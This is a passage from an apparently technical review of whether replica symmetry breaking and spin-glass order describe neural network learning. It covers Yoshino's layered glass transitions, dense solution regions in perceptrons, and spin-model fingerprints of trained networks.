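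These networks had one hidden layer, so $H = 2$. The spin-glass loss is then a quadratic function on a sphere with only two minima, equally deep and at opposite points, so it has no band of competing minima and no replica symmetry breaking. The spin-glass energies that Choromanska and colleagues plot, roughly between $-1.6$ and $-1.3$, fit $H = 3$ instead. The narrowing of the losses is therefore not evidence for a band of minima in the networks they trained. Many quantities fluctuate less in larger systems for simpler reasons.

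The mapping also removes the labels. Since the simplified output is equally likely to be positive or negative, multiplying it by a label does not change its distribution. A network with correct labels and one with random labels get the same loss function, so the model cannot explain why only the first generalises. Choromanska and colleagues describe the assumptions as "possibly unrealistic".

Gabrié and colleagues describe other comparisons that do not rely on this mapping. In 2014, Dauphin and co-workers found numerically that high-error critical points in deep networks are mostly saddles, as in random Gaussian landscapes. In 2018, Baity-Jesi and co-workers compared gradient descent in networks with the dynamics of a spherical spin glass. They found ageing, in which a system changes more slowly the longer it has been running, and signs that flat directions become more common as the training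 error falls. Both studies found similarities in landscapes or dynamics, but neither measured overlaps between Gibbs samples.

### Glass transitions that start at both ends

*From complex to simple* (Yoshino, 2020) applies the replica method directly to a deep network and compares replicas by both their weights and their neuron states. The network has width $N$, $L$ layers of real-valued weights, and neurons that output only the sign of their weighted sum. It must map $\alpha N$ random input patterns to random output patterns. Yoshino also treats the hidden neurons' states as variables, each constrained to match the sign of the neuron's weighted sum, so that only neighbouring layers interact. The replicas are networks with the same input and output patterns, and each layer has one overlap matrix for the weights and another for the neuron states.

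When $\alpha$ is below about 2.03, different replicas have zero overlap in every hidden layer. Yoshino calls this state a liquid, because the network can move freely among its solutions. At about 2.03 there is a glass transition, and the overlaps become positive in the layers next to the input and the output. The next layer in from each end follows at about 15.9. Each further layer needs about 2.8 times as much data as the one before, so the thickness of the glassy region grows only like $\log\alpha$, and the middle of a deep enough network stays liquid.

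Yoshino gives each overlap matrix Parisi's form with 100 steps. Just after the first transition, the outermost layers have full replica symmetry breaking. When the second layers freeze, the function $q(x)$ in those layers has nearly a single step, and the outermost layers gain an extra step. The steps occur at the same values of $x in all the layers. Since $1-x$ is the probability that two solutions belong to the same cluster, Yoshino infers that the same clusters extend through several layers. The broadest clusters disappear first as one moves inward from either end. Two networks that share only a broad cluster have similar weights near the ends and unrelated weights further inside. The ultrametric tree loses one level after another, until the middle is replica symmetric.

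Yoshino also let the input patterns vary between replicas, with overlaps that already formed a Parisi hierarchy. The hidden layers kept the part of the hierarchy with high overlaps, while the low overlaps fell to zero.

With a teacher, the Nishimori condition makes the solution replica symmetric, but the overlaps have a similar profile. The student agrees with the teacher near both ends of the network and is unrelated to it in the middle. This is puzzling because an unrelated middle should prevent the student from finding the teacher's weights on both sides. Yoshino suggests that in a network of finite width, a weak correlation of order $\log N/N$ survives in the middle and connects the two ends. The argument starts the student at the teacher's weights and lets it drift away, which Yoshino concedes is artificial. In simulations of learning, the layers showed different degrees of glassy slowing,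 which the finite width cut short.

The theory neglects loops of interactions between layers. For example, when two neurons receive signals from the same two neurons in the layer below, the four weights connecting them form a closed loop. Leaving out such loops makes the solution symmetric between the input and output ends of the network, although a real network computes in only one direction. Yoshino acknowledges this, and adds that the approximation does not properly describe fluctuations along the depth of the network.

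It also leads to a wrong capacity. Because the middle stays liquid until $\alpha$ is exponentially large in the depth, Yoshino concludes that the storage capacity grows exponentially with $L$. Cover's method of counting labellings rules this out. A neuron with $N$ inputs can label $\alpha N$ patterns in at most about $(e\alpha)^N$ ways when $\alpha$ is at least 1. A layer of $N$ neurons can therefore produce at most $(e\alpha)^{N^2}$ sets of states from given inputs, and $L$ layers at most $(e\alpha)^{LN^2}$. There are $2^{\alpha N^2}$ possible sets of output patterns, so the network can fit typical random outputs only if

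$$\alpha \le L\log_2(e\alpha).$$

For 20 layers, this means $\alpha$ must be below about 178, but Yoshino's solutions at that depth extend to $\alpha = 4{,}000$. At large $\alpha$, the theory therefore describes networks that do not exist. The true capacity can grow only slightly faster than the depth. The first few transitions lie below the limit, so counting does not rule out the layered picture for smaller amounts of data, though a calculation that included the loops could still change that picture.

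### Isolated solutions and dense regions

A third approach starts from a case where the Gibbs distribution fails to describe learning. In a perceptron with binary weights, typical solutions are isolated, meaning that reaching another solution requires changing a finite fraction of the weights. Finding such a solution should take exponentially long, yet several algorithms fit the data quickly.

In 2015, Baldassi, Zecchina and co-workers proposed that these algorithms find rare solutions with many others nearby. They measured this with the local entropy,

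$$S(d, w) = \frac1N\log\mathcal N(w, d),$$

where $\mathcal N(w,d)$ is the number of solutions that differ from $w$ in exactly $dN$ weights. To find solutions with a high local entropy, they gave each solution $\tilde w$ a weight that grows with its number of neighbours. The corresponding free energy is

$$\mathcal F(d,y) = -\frac{1}{Ny}\,\mathbb E\log\sum_{\tilde w}\mathcal N(\tilde w,d)^y .$$

As $y$ approaches 0, all solutions count equally, and the isolated ones dominate. Suppose there are $e^{0.3N}$ isolated solutions and a dense region containing $e^{0.1N}$ solutions. For $N = 1{,}000$, a uniformly chosen solution lies in the dense region with probability about $10^{-87}$. Raising $y$ shifts the weight to the dense region. Baldassi and co-workers raised $y$ until the entropy of the reference solutions $\tilde w$ fell to zero, beyond which the calculation would describe less than one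 solution.

Zecchina and Perrupato summarise the results in their 2026 review. For random labels, the calculation gives solutions with exponentially many close neighbours at every $\alpha$ below the capacity of 0.833. Above about 0.77, the local entropy no longer rises steadily with distance, and the replica-symmetric calculation becomes inconsistent. They report the conjecture that the densest regions form one connected structure below this value and break into separate pieces above it. Learning would then be hard for all efficient algorithms between 0.77 and 0.833, even though solutions exist. When a teacher network generates the labels, the corresponding threshold is about 1.1, and the teacher is the only solution above 1.245.

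Dense solutions also generalise better than isolated ones, according to a replica calculation that Gabrié and colleagues describe. One reason may be that the dense regions form around large-margin solutions, which tolerate noise in the input. These are rarer than typical solutions and closer to one another, and solutions with smaller margins surround them in a nested structure.

The same approach offers an explanation of why extra weights help. Zecchina and Perrupato describe a network with a fixed random hidden layer and trainable binary readout weights, which learns from examples labelled by a binary perceptron. With the amount of data fixed, solutions appear once the hidden layer reaches a certain width. At first the typical solutions are isolated and the dense ones belong to separate clusters, which join at a larger width. None of the algorithms tested could fit the data before the clusters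 joined, although solutions already existed.

Dense regions can also occur among neuron states. Zecchina and Perrupato consider a recurrent network with random asymmetric couplings between neurons and a coupling $J_D$ from each neuron to itself. For any positive $J_D$, the dynamics has exponentially many fixed points, most of them isolated and unstable. There are also rare dense clusters of stable states, but up to $J_D \approx 0.1$ they are separate and probably impossible to find. Between 0.1 and 0.8, regions that connect them appear and efficient algorithms can reach stable states, while the network's own dynamics is still chaotic. Above 0.8, the network settles into such states by itself. The annealed average gives the right free energy here, so typical states do not require replica symmetry breaking.

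The perceptron calculations do not rely on replica symmetry breaking either. The typical solutions are replica symmetric, and Baldassi and co-workers assumed symmetry between the reference solutions as well. For integer $y$, each reference solution comes with $y$ neighbours, so the replicas form groups, as in Parisi's one-step matrix. But the weighting creates these groups, whereas in a system with broken replica symmetry they arise because the Gibbs distribution itself splits into regions. Zecchina and Perrupato make a similar distinction when they associate the existence of solutions with the dominant states and learning with rare regions. They add that full replica symmetry breaking can play a crucial role in models with continuous variables.

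For deep networks, most of the evidence is numerical. The counterpart of a dense region is a flat minimum, around which the loss stays low. One way to look for flat minima is to train $y$ copies $w^1,\dots,w^y$ of a network together, with a force that pulls them towards a central copy $w$:

$$\mathcal L_R = \sum_{a=1}^{y}\mathcal L(w^a) + \gamma\sum_{a=1}^{y} d(w, w^a).$$

Gabrié and colleagues report that researchers have applied this method to deep networks, and that flatter minima tend to generalise better in experiments. In the tree committee machine, however, flatter minima can generalise worse. The success of such methods would support the importance of flat regions, but it would not show whether the Gibbs distribution breaks replica symmetry.

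### Turning a network into a magnet

*Neural Networks as Spin Models* (Barney, Winer and Galitski, 2024) treats individual multilayer perceptrons as spin systems. Each neuron becomes a spin of $+1$ or $-1$, and each weight becomes a coupling that acts equally in both directions. Replicas are patterns of neuron states with the same couplings.

Before training, the couplings are random and the system is a layered Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. Suppose that it has $K$ layers of equal width $N$, including the input and the output, and weights of variance $C/N$. Barney and colleagues find that the replica-symmetric solution becomes unstable below the temperature

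$$T_c = \sqrt{2C\cos\frac{\pi}{K+1}} .$$

For $C = 1$ this temperature is 1.32 with five layers and approaches 1.41 in a very deep network. It is higher than in the original model, where it is 1, because most neurons interact with two layers. Replica symmetry therefore breaks in a spin system built from an ordinary untrained network.

After training, the weights are no longer independent random numbers, so one cannot average over them. Barney and colleagues used the Thouless-Anderson-Palmer equations, which apply to one given set of couplings. If $m_i$ is the average state of spin $i$, they read

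$$m_i = \tanh\Big(\beta\sum_j J_{ij}m_j - \beta^2 m_i\sum_j J_{ij}^2(1-m_j^2)\Big).$$

The second term removes the part of the signal that spin $i$ caused by influencing its neighbours. At high temperature the only solution is $m_i = 0$ for every spin. As the system cools, other solutions appear, and their number at the transition shows what kind of order forms. A spin glass has a very large number of them, while a ferromagnet has two, a pattern and its reverse.

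Barney and colleagues trained two networks with three hidden layers of 512 neurons on handwritten digits. One used ReLU and reached an error rate of 1.9 per cent, and the other used two-valued neurons and reached 2.7 per cent. In both, the glass transition disappeared within the first few passes through the data. A few eigenvalues of the coupling matrix separated from the rest, and a single pattern and its reverse became dominant at the transition. They call this a hidden order and suggest that it encodes the classification task. Its transition temperature then grew as a power of the training time. With a learning rate 100 times smaller, the change came several passes later.

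So in this system training removes the glass phase, at least near the transition. Barney and colleagues solved the equations only for small $m_i$, so they could not tell whether more solutions appear at much lower temperatures. They point out that if the largest eigenvalue is far enough from the others, a single pattern may remain down to zero temperature.

*A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) uses the same construction and samples the spin system directly. At each temperature, Li draws 1,000 replicas and averages the absolute overlap $|Q_{ab}|$ over all pairs. Li uses the resulting curve of overlap against temperature as a fingerprint of the network.

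In a block of three 256-neuron layers trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the curve differed from that of a random network below a temperature of about 2.5. It kept changing after the training loss and test accuracy had levelled off. Noisy labels produced high overlaps that persisted at higher temperatures. Li also trained a network to give a fixed response to a secret random pattern, then rescaled its weights to match the usual distribution at initialisation. The difference was still visible in the curve. After light further training on normal data, the network remained vulnerable to the secret pattern. Its curve differed from that of a network trained at a higher learning rate, although both had similar accuracy.

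The fingerprint may therefore be useful for inspecting networks, but an average overlap cannot detect replica symmetry breaking. The average is 0.4 if every pair of replicas has an overlap of 0.4, which is replica symmetric, but also if half the pairs have an overlap of 0.8 and the rest 0, which breaks the symmetry. Li attributes the high overlaps in trained networks to metastable states, local minima that trap the system for a long time. The hidden order that Barney and colleagues found offers a simpler explanation. With one dominant pattern and its reverse, all the absolute overlaps are nearly equal, and they rise as the system cools. Li notes that the study uses only the average and that a fuller description would need the structure of the overlaps.

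Even clear replica symmetry breaking in such a spin system would not show that it occurs in the original network. Signals in a feedforward network travel one way, and the input fixes all the activations. The spin system has no input, and its neurons influence one another in both directions. Many of its low-energy states may be patterns of activity that the network never produces.

### Trees of networks and latent codes

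A more direct test of ultrametricity would be to train many networks on the same data and compare the distances between their weight vectors. In most triangles formed by three weight vectors, the two longest sides should be nearly equal, and the triangles should not all be equilateral. The second condition is needed because distances between independent random vectors with 10,000 components vary by only about half a per cent, so these vectors meet the first condition too. Hierarchical clustering alone is not evidence of ultrametricity, because it returns a tree for any data.

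Two networks can compute the same function but have almost no overlap if their hidden neurons are in a different order. Yoshino's theory avoids this problem by assuming that all replicas use the same order. In an experiment, one would first have to match the neurons of each pair of networks, and the matching could create some of the structure seen in the overlaps. Independent training runs are also not Gibbs samples, so even a true hierarchy among them need not follow Parisi's theory.

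Other researchers have looked for similar structure in a network's responses to different inputs. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure*, study autoencoders. These networks compress an input into a list of numbers, the latent code, and then reconstruct the input from it. For an input $x$ and a fixed decoder $D$, the energy of a code $z$ is

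$$H_x(z) = \ell\big(x, D(z)\big) + R(z),$$

where $\ell$ is the reconstruction error and $R$ is a penalty that favours certain codes. Ascárate and colleagues treat the components of the code as spins and measure the overlaps between codes of different inputs.

Each input has its own energy function, so these codes are not replicas. Their overlaps can take several values just because the inputs fall into classes. For example, if a dataset has ten equally common classes, and codes have an overlap of 0.8 within a class and 0 between classes, a random pair has an overlap of 0.8 with probability 0.1. One-step replica symmetry breaking with $m = 0.9$ can give the same overlap distribution. A proper test would hold one input and the decoder fixed, draw many codes from the Gibbs distribution of the resulting energy function, and compare those codes.

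Ascárate and colleagues also partly impose the order they observe. Their penalty pushes all the codes towards a chosen direction, much as a magnetic field aligns spins, so the overlaps become positive. They describe a nested ordering in which different angles of the code settle at different strengths of the penalty, but they state that it is not Parisi's hierarchy. They report that the penalty improves image generation and the detection of unusual inputs, which is a reason to use it whether or not replica symmetry breaking occurs.

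### Gibbs samples and trained networks

Gabrié and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023 and judged that replica computations "apparently fall short" of describing how deep networks learn in general. They saw more progress in simplified linear networks, untrained networks and scaling laws, which relate performance to network and dataset size. Barbier and colleagues have since extended replica theory to networks with several wide hidden layers, but their theory is replica symmetric. Sampling the inputs of untrained networks also provides little support for replica symmetry breaking, since only those with a sine activation showed it among the shallow networks that Winer and Hanin examined.

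Gabrié and colleagues also stress that effective training algorithms do not sample solutions uniformly and seem to favour those that generalise well. At zero temperature, practically all Gibbs samples come from the regions of solutions with the most volume, but gradient descent can end in a much smaller region. With the right kind of noise added, gradient descent would eventually sample the Gibbs distribution, but this could take exponentially long in a landscape with high barriers. Ordinary training has a different kind of noise, which comes from using a few examples at a time.

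Replica symmetry breaking can still be relevant to training. Annesi and colleagues' predictions for gradient descent held even in the phase where replica symmetry is broken, and Montanari and Zhou's Parisi-type formula describes what a particular algorithm achieves. But both results concern the weights of simple networks with Gaussian inputs. A single step of symmetry breaking was accurate enough for Annesi and colleagues' network, so the agreement between their predictions and gradient descent does not show that the network's solutions form a tree.
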